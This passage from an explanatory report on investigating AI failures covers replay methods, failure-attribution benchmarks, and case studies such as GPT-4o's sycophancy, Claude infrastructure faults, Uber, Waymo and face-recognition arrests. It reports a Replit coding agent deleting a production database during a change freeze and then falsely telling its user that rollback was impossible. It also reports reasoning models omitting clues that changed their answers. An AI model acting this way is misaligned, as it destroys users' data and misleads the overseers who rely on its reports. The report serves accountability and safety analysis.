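California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.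 That is too little information to reconstruct a failure. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders will get an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California.

Contracts may be a more practical route. A shop can require its supplier to keep old model versions available and store logs for a year. Insurers could ask for more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling any major AI claim.

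### Replay, step by step

Replay needs no access to the weights. The shop can do it through the same connection that its assistant uses every day.

The shop must first identify which version of the model answered on 3 March. Suppliers often sell a model under a general name that points to the newest version, alongside dated versions that stay fixed. If the assistant used the general name, the shop may have only the supplier's word for which version answered, and the supplier may no longer run it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact version, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. They say investigators still lack this capability.

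Next, the shop has to restore the context by giving the model its full recorded input in the original order and with the original settings, including the one that controls how randomly it picks words. The shop should paste in the saved pages instead of letting the assistant search again, because the store may have changed since March and a new search could return different results.

The shop then repeats the run 200 times with nothing altered, because the model might answer differently each time. It writes down beforehand what it will count, then finds that 30 answers, or 15%, promise 60 days. This step also tests the reconstruction. If the false promise had never come back, the most likely reasons would include a wrong version or missing context.

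Finally, the shop removes the old page, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the conversation another 200 times. This time, 4 answers (2%) promise 60 days. If the page made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide fewer than once in 100,000 such experiments. It would be wise to alternate runs with and without the page, so that an unannounced update halfway through affects both equally.

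The shop has to decide what, if anything, to put in the page's place. Deleting the page shows what would have happened without it, while replacing it with the current page shows what would have happened if someone had kept it up to date. Replacement is closer to the repair the shop would actually make, and it might well give a different failure rate from deletion.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on external systems. To repeat a run in which an agent edited files and queried a database, investigators need copies of both from before the run. Chen and colleagues supply a runnable copy of the system with each failure in their benchmark. A company that didn't save its database in that earlier state can replay the agent's words but not the effects of its actions.

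### From failure rates to one customer

The two rates describe repeated runs, but the customer wants to know about the one answer she received. The probability of necessity connects the rates to that answer. It is the chance that the failure would not have occurred without a factor, given that the factor was present and the failure occurred.

As in the earlier system-prompt example, let Y(page) and Y(none) be the outcomes of the same run with and without the old page, with 1 for a false promise. The probability of necessity, PN, is the share of failures with the page that would have disappeared without it:

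PN = [P(Y(page) = 1) − P(Y(page) = 1 and Y(none) = 1)] / P(Y(page) = 1)

Nobody can observe how many runs would have failed both ways. But runs that fail both ways can't be more common than runs that fail without the page, and those make up 2%. Therefore:

PN ≥ (0.15 − 0.02) / 0.15 = 1 − 0.02/0.15 ≈ 0.87

Counting gives the same result. Of the 30 failures with the page, at most about 4 would have happened anyway, so the page was necessary for at least about 26 of the 30, or 0.87. The probability that the page was necessary for a given failure is therefore between 0.87 and 1. It is exactly 0.87 if the page never prevents a false promise that the model would have made without it. Even 0.87 is well above the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use.

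The bound rests on several assumptions. The replays must have the same chance of failure as the original conversation, so they must use the same model version, context and settings. Removing the page must change nothing else, and the page must have been in the model's input on 3 March. The calculation also treats 15% and 2% as exact, although they are only estimates from 200 runs. Allowing for sampling error, the data are compatible with a lower bound from about 63% to 95%. Even the low end of that range is above 50%, but an expert witness who said "at least 87%" without giving the range would overstate the evidence.

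If the log is gone and the shop can't be sure the assistant retrieved the page, it can use the same counts in place of the invented likelihoods in the earlier Bayesian example. The assistant is 7.5 times as likely to promise 60 days with the page as without it. Starting from even odds that the page was retrieved, the promise raises the chance to 88%. The chance that the page was both retrieved and necessary for the promise is then at least about three-quarters.

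The page's probability of necessity is high even though the page misled the model in only 15% of runs. The figure of 0.87 is also not a share of the blame. Suppose the shop keeps the old page and tries a different model, which promises 60 days in only 2 of 200 runs. By the same reasoning, the probability that the original model was necessary is at least 1 − 0.01/0.15, or 0.93. Both figures can be right because the failure needed both the page and a model likely to repeat it. The supplier therefore can't argue that the page bears 87% of the responsibility and its model only 13%.

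### When the failure won't come back

Suppose instead that the shop runs the conversation 300 times and the assistant never promises 60 days. The model could still be at fault, because 300 runs can miss a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p ≈ 0.01. The shop can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

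A rate below 1% can still hurt many people. An assistant that misquotes the rule in 0.5% of 10,000 such conversations makes 50 false promises, yet 300 replays would miss a rate of 0.5% about 22% of the time. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the shop would need some 30,000 clean runs. (Replaying large samples of ordinary traffic to forecast failure rates is a different use of the method, and belongs with the evidence on prediction.)

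The shop picked this conversation out of thousands because it went wrong. Investigators should expect a conversation chosen this way to contain a rare failure, so if they can't reproduce the failure, that is weak evidence that the customer made it up.

### The model's own account

Asking a system why it failed is easy, and the answer usually sounds sensible, but it may not match whatever produced the action. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes new text, based largely on the same transcript that investigators can read for themselves.

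In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added clues to questions, found cases where a clue changed the model's answer, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that reasoning can read well and still omit something that changed the answer. The old page could therefore have affected the answer even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

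An incident from July 2025 allows a similar check outside the laboratory. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission, "panicked" and destroyed months of work.

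Some of this was true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. But the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, although it described the feature as affecting the development environment. The claim of "months of work" looks doubtful too. The day before announcing the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he was three and a half days into the project, so the phrase could be accurate only if it referred to the data.

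No log could confirm that the agent "panicked". But the agent's account linked the panic to database queries that came back empty, and Replit could test whether those empty results contributed to the deletion. It could restore the session, run it repeatedly with the empty results and with normal ones, and compare how often the agent deletes the database. If deletions were much rarer with normal results, the empty results would be a contributing factor, and the word "panicked" would add nothing to the explanation.

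Lemkin's prompting may also have shaped these statements, because models often go along with what a user implies. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent confessed after he pushed it, and he also asked it to score the severity of its actions out of 100. A simple control would be to give the agent the same transcript and accuse it of something it didn't do. If it confessed to that too, its confession to the deletion would be very weak evidence.

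The false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might not have tried to recover data that still existed. Investigators can check a model's claims about events against records, and can use replays to test its claims about what caused them.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, so developers have begun to use other models to search it. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error such a tool has to find. An agent filling in a reimbursement checklist misread a grade of B as an A at step 26. At step 75 it applied a full allowance where the rules gave 80%, and at step 83 it entered an inflated amount. The tool should trace the error visible at step 83 back to step 26.

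Automated failure attribution hardly worked in 2025. On the Who&When benchmark, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. The 2026 results are clearly better but still far from reliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest results on Who&When.

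| Test | Failed runs | Best score for the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | TraceElephant, complete records | 30%, or 33% when the tool could also re-run the system |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When | 52% on short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra), 39% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 270 desktop and robot-style tasks | 41 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses |

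The rows use different failures and models, so readers can't use the table to rank the tools. The samples are also small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of 28, in which case 39% would be 11 correct answers. Naming the responsible agent is still easier than naming the step, and Claude Opus 5 named the correct agent in 82% of the long runs.

Part of the difficulty is that people don't always agree on which step caused a failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical step in two sets of failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120. Definitions also differ. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, while Chen and colleagues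 look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, though someone else could reasonably blame the first agent. Identifying either agent is useful to the developer, even if the definition being used counts that choice as wrong.

One way to get an undisputed answer is to insert the error deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only mistakes that turned success into failure, so each label rests on a real comparison with and without the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because tools already score close to the maximum on them.

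However, planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that judged each step without using the rest of the run. On the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps. In one of those systems, the planting process happened to leave no written reasoning after the error, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

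The ranking reversed on another benchmark, which also includes failures that agents produced on their own. A similar classifier found 20% of the 55 natural failures, while GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, found 54.5%. Near-perfect scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would do on a real incident.

The most worrying result for an investigator may be how convincing the wrong explanations are. Zhao and colleagues asked tools to explain how each error led to the final failure. The best set-up overall scored 85 out of 100 for how well the log supported the links in its explanations. Compared with the human reconstruction, the same explanations scored 15 for the events and 3 for the connections between them. Exact matching is a harsh test, since two sound accounts might pick out different events. Even so, a reader who checked only whether each sentence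 agreed with the log would accept many explanations that named the wrong origin.

These tools are best used to produce a shortlist of suspected steps. An investigator can then correct each one and rerun the agent from there to see whether it succeeds. When Chen and colleagues let a tool do this itself, accuracy rose by only three points, which suggests that rerunning can't help much if the step that caused the failure isn't on the list.

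### Looking inside the model

White-box methods could replace some of this guesswork. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to an output, and activation probing looks for information in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard both as indicators rather than proof of a cause, because in large models the results are often approximate, depend on the analyst's assumptions, and are hard for others to reproduce. Retraining the model without the suspect examples and checking whether the failure went away would be a firmer test, but that is rarely affordable for a large model.

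Zheng and colleagues gave seven small open models records of failed runs and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the faulty step from the models' internal activations. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen, the probe identified the step in 48% of the short runs. When asked directly, the same model identified it in only 14%, even with the best of three ways of asking. The probe's result is promising, though it still missed the faulty step in more than half of the short runs. The activations apparently held information about the error that didn't reach the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues then altered the model's internal signals to carry more of that information into its output, which raised the accuracy of its answers to 30%.

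The probe was trained on labelled failures, unlike the model's own answers, so the gap may overstate how much information the model left out of its answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, with no probe, also did slightly better on the same short runs. The experiment examined a model that was diagnosing another system's failure from a record, so it doesn't show what happened inside the system that failed.

Real incidents that either method has publicly explained are hard to find. The case in which a provider traces fraud to poisoned training examples with high confidence is hypothetical, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their framework across real investigations. Developers may have had more success in private. For now, an outsider who wants to know why a deployed system failed would usually learn more from a complete log and a frozen copy of the model than from examining its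 weights.

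## What have investigations of particular failures found?

The most detailed public explanations of language-model failures come from the companies that built the models. These companies can examine everything, but they decide what to publish. Failures of driverless cars and face recognition are a useful comparison, because federal investigators, regulators and courts have obtained records in those cases that companies and police forces might not have volunteered.

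### Flattery in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did more than pay compliments. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

OpenAI investigated with full access to the model and its training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the likely cause was in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

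Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problem. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and measures their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, yet none of its release checks measured it. The company released the model based on the evaluation and A/B results despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

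The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI suspects that training on those same ratings helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. Training and testing both used the ratings, so they could fail together, like NASA's two valves with the same manufacturing defect.

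Restoring the old version showed that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but not which part. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI suggested that several changes had combined to cause it, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The company could test this by training a version with each of the eight possible combinations of these three changes and measuring how sycophantic each version is. OpenAI reported no such experiment, so the role of the thumbs-up signal remains plausible but unproven.

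A year later the company published a better-supported explanation of a much less serious problem: its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

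OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggests that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. This is much stronger evidence than a list of possible causes, but weaker than a comparison between training runs that differ only in the suspected reward. GPT-5.5 couldn't provide that comparison because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause.

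### Faults in the machinery around Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's model Claude had got worse. The company eventually found three faults in the infrastructure that ran the model, all unrelated to training, and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

| Fault | What went wrong | What users could see | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
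| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Misconfigured servers gave high probability to words that should have been rare | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Three models, for up to nine days |
| Compiler bug | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes lost the best one | Erratic quality | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

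The faults overlapped, and each affected different users on different platforms. The routing fault began on 5 August but stayed small until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

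Engineers could separate the faults partly because the faults left different traces. A stray Thai word, for example, pointed to the step that picks words. For the compiler bug, the engineers wrote a small program that triggered the error on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Reproducing the bug in Claude was much harder, because whether it appeared depended on what the computer had just done and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

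In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug, and the workaround happened to hide the bug as well. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The failure required both the bug and the removal of the workaround.

Anthropic gives several reasons its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the tests were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A rough calculation suggests that noise could have hidden a fault this small. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If every misrouted question had failed, the initial 0.8% misrouting rate would have lowered the score by about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves a score on 1,000 fresh questions by about 1.3 points. Tests that bypass the live servers can't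 detect a routing fault at all, and Anthropic promised to start running quality tests on those servers continuously.

Some of the diagnosis remained uncertain. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the suspect code there as a precaution. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic stated on 12 September that one of the issues affected Opus 3, but in the postmortem it wrote only that the compiler bug "could have" affected that model.

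Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.
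- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Of these, only the first could have caused complaints in early March.

Internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence at the reduced reasoning setting, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed. The deletion bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. So a test that could detect the prompt problem existed, or was at least easy to assemble, but Anthropic hadn't run it before release.

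### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate companies. Its investigators had the car's recorded data, video of the operator, and Uber's cooperation.

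The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

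About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking, as METRO Magazine reported. The last safeguard was the human operator, who was looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph, according to the NTSB.

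The investigators also found that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash, supervised the remaining operators poorly, and had inadequate procedures for assessing risk. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes over the preceding 18 months, but these gave little warning of this one because in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

Volvo and Uber tested some of these causes by experiment. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its later software on the recorded sensor data and found that the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the collision. Both companies had an interest in the results, although Volvo's reflected poorly on Uber's decision to deactivate Volvo's system.

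The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings, weak state oversight and Herzberg's own crossing as contributing factors. The evidence alone doesn't require that ranking, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death and, according to Volvo's figures, the car's factory brakes would have too. The ranking seems to reflect a judgement about whose job it was to stop the car. Prosecutors had already decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

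An independent investigation also leaves a record that others can examine. Fortune (2019) reported that the board released more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents two weeks before it met to determine the cause. Someone who disagrees with the ranking can use the same evidence to argue for a different one.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to explain the same kind of failure twice in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, covers 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, when the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

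In the filing, Waymo attributed these failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. The two causes need different fixes, because better perception wouldn't stop a car that recognises a construction zone and enters it anyway. Waymo changed both the software's perception and its priorities, and arranged better information about planned closures. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The filing doesn't include any test of the new software or a count of how many of the 13 cases involved each cause.

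The problem recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes the two incidents that prompted California to bar Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. It filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

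The recurrence is evidence against the first explanation, or at least against the first repair. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo missed a cause, fixed the right causes only for some road layouts, or introduced a new problem with later software. They also can't tell whether the repair helped a little without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The raw counts were 13 in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn. If the autumn mileage were three times as high, the rate per mile would have fallen substantially.

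Incidents are also tricky to count because cars that share software can repeat the same mistake. The seven Waymos that entered the same closure made something closer to one mistake than to the seven separate mistakes that seven human drivers would have made, so the spring incidents amount to perhaps three independent failures.

Waymo's overall record looks excellent by comparison. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives as 271 million miles. Together, the 82% and 841 figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

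Comparisons like this depend on matching human drivers to the same kinds of roads and counting crashes in the same way. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. But Waymo is not the only source to find that its cars crash less often. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

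The 82% figure and California's ban are compatible. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn lane incidents, so incidents like these would not appear in its injury statistics however often they happened. The 271 million miles also cover driving only through June 2026. Most of them were probably on city streets, because Waymo had offered the public freeway rides only since November 2025, and in just five areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

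The absence of collisions in the lane incidents isn't very reassuring. Even if the 11 autumn incidents had been independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident. The average safety record over all driving can be very good while one rare situation remains dangerous, and road workers are exposed mainly to that situation.

Another of Waymo's repairs is in doubt. In late 2025 the company updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that the federal regulator is now examining whether the update worked, because most of the known violations came after the date Waymo gave for the fix.

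### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Unlike most of the other cases, face recognition had a large public test that measured the relevant error in advance. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms had higher rates for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. When algorithms searched a whole database for a match, false positives were higher for African American women. The differences varied widely between algorithms and were very small for some of the most accurate ones.

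In January 2020, a few weeks after that report came out, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a watch theft he had not committed. Hill (2020) reconstructed the case for the New York Times in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The state police had searched a database using a grainy still from the shop's security video, and the search returned Williams's driving licence photograph. They warned in their report that the match was not probable cause for an arrest. Detroit police then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

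The line-up added very little to the face search, but the police treated it as independent evidence. A face search selects people who resemble the person in the image, so someone who then compares the selected photograph with the same image will naturally see a resemblance, whether or not the person selected is guilty.

A larger database makes this worse. If police search 10 million photographs with an algorithm that wrongly matches one in a million, they should expect it to match about ten innocent people, even if the thief isn't in the database. For a group with a false-positive rate ten times as high, the same number of photographs would produce about 100 false matches.

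Williams may have been arrested because the algorithm was less accurate for Black faces, but the case records don't prove it. The companies whose algorithms Michigan used had taken part in the federal tests, but an average result on good-quality photographs doesn't explain why one poor image produced a wrong match. The records are much clearer about the police. Detectives had a written warning and could have asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft before arresting him.

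The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by a face match without other evidence linking them to the crime. It identified eight known wrongful arrests. Police could have ruled out most of those suspects with basic checks, such as looking into an alibi or comparing tattoos. In one of the eight, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

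Much of the detail in the Detroit cases became public because the people arrested sued. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. This changes police procedure, not the algorithm, and it would protect suspects of every group even if the algorithm's error rates stayed unequal.

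### When developers investigate themselves

Outsiders can check only parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. Users saw the flattery and the stray Thai characters, so the symptoms and their timing aren't in doubt. In an outside analysis of Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and reasoned less. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judges that these symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic gave. The match supports Anthropic's account but doesn't rule out a fourth cause, and only Anthropic could examine its servers.

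Claims about motive are harder still to check. Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to make them faster to resume. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected the real aim was to save money. Either motive would have led to the same code and the same bug. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 statement that it never reduces quality because of demand may well be true, but the three bugs can't prove it.

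Companies' damaging admissions deserve more trust than their reassurances. OpenAI admitted that it ignored its own testers, and Anthropic admitted that it knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, but more reason to stress that a fault was accidental, limited and already fixed. Even a candid account can be selective, because an engineering bug is less embarrassing to admit than a decision to cut costs. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated Anthropic's postmortem but didn't trust that it covered every issue.

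The Uber case suggests that outside investigators don't need to gather all the evidence themselves. The NTSB relied on Uber's data and on simulations by Uber and Volvo, but it chose the questions, published the supporting documents and reached its own conclusion. California's regulator took a more limited approach with Waymo. It didn't need to know why the cars kept entering closed lanes to make their return conditional on evidence that the next fix works. That is a reasonable way to protect road workers, but it leaves Waymo to explain the failures.

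### Causes outside the model, and tests that might have helped

In all of these cases except the goblins, something outside the trained model contributed to the failure or allowed it to reach the public.

| Failure | Causes outside the model | Relevant test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The decision to release despite testers' doubts | No sycophancy test among the release checks |
| Claude, 2025 | All three infrastructure faults | General quality tests, too noisy to detect them |
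| Claude Code, 2026 | Reasoning setting, deletion bug, system prompt | A slight drop at the lower setting; the prompt passed a narrower set of tests |
| Uber | Braking delay, deactivated brakes, distracted operator, weak supervision | No known test for people crossing outside a crosswalk |
| Waymo | Poor information about planned closures | No published test |
| Face recognition | Misleading line-ups, unchecked alibis | Public tests showing large differences between groups |

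This pattern may partly reflect what investigators are able to find. An engineer can identify a wrong line of code or a missing rule, but nobody can yet identify the weights that made GPT-4o flatter people, so causes inside a model are probably under-reported.

Of these failures, GPT-4o's is the one a benchmark would most likely have caught. Researchers had published tests of sycophancy by 2023, and OpenAI added such tests to its release process after the failure. The company hasn't reported the withdrawn version's score on an existing test, so we don't know whether one would have detected the change. In Uber's case, a simple track test with a person walking a bicycle across the road might well have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to think of including it.

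An ordinary benchmark had little chance of catching the Claude faults of 2025, because benchmarks compare models and these models hadn't changed. Catching the faults would have required testing the live service often, with enough questions to detect a small drop in quality. Waymo's case is harder to judge. Simulated construction zones could reveal some failures, but Waymo returned its cars to the freeways after a repair it considered adequate, and any tests behind that decision evidently missed the layouts that caused problems in the autumn.

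In Detroit, an algorithm with better test results would have returned fewer innocent people, but still some. The police arrested Williams despite a written warning that a match was not enough for an arrest. Even a benchmark that measured the algorithm perfectly would not have measured how the detective acted on its results.

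## What can be learned from counting and coding many incidents?

Six well-documented failures are too few to show whether AI failures usually have causes outside the model. Incident databases cover far more events, and researchers use them to count harms and classify causes. But these databases include only incidents that someone noticed and published, and they contain almost no information about uses that went well.

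### How a news story becomes a data point

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors review each submission before people and software classify it. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). These reports cover far fewer incidents, because one event can attract many news stories. The database had about 3,000 reports on some 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) described their work as editors in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

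Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the AI Incident Database, which is edited by people, with the OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. Human editing gives the AI Incident Database better records, but the database adds them more slowly and leans towards English-language media and high-profile events. The OECD monitor listed 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

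Part of that gap comes from deciding what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or one for each family, and note that nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. The same counting problem arises when a popular chatbot repeats one mistake to thousands of people.

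These choices can change a total by orders of magnitude. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicide among US users. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But two of the 2025 entries described problems affecting large numbers of people, and the model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The same records therefore support either a sixfold rise or a rise of at least 5,000-fold.

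### How coders assign a cause

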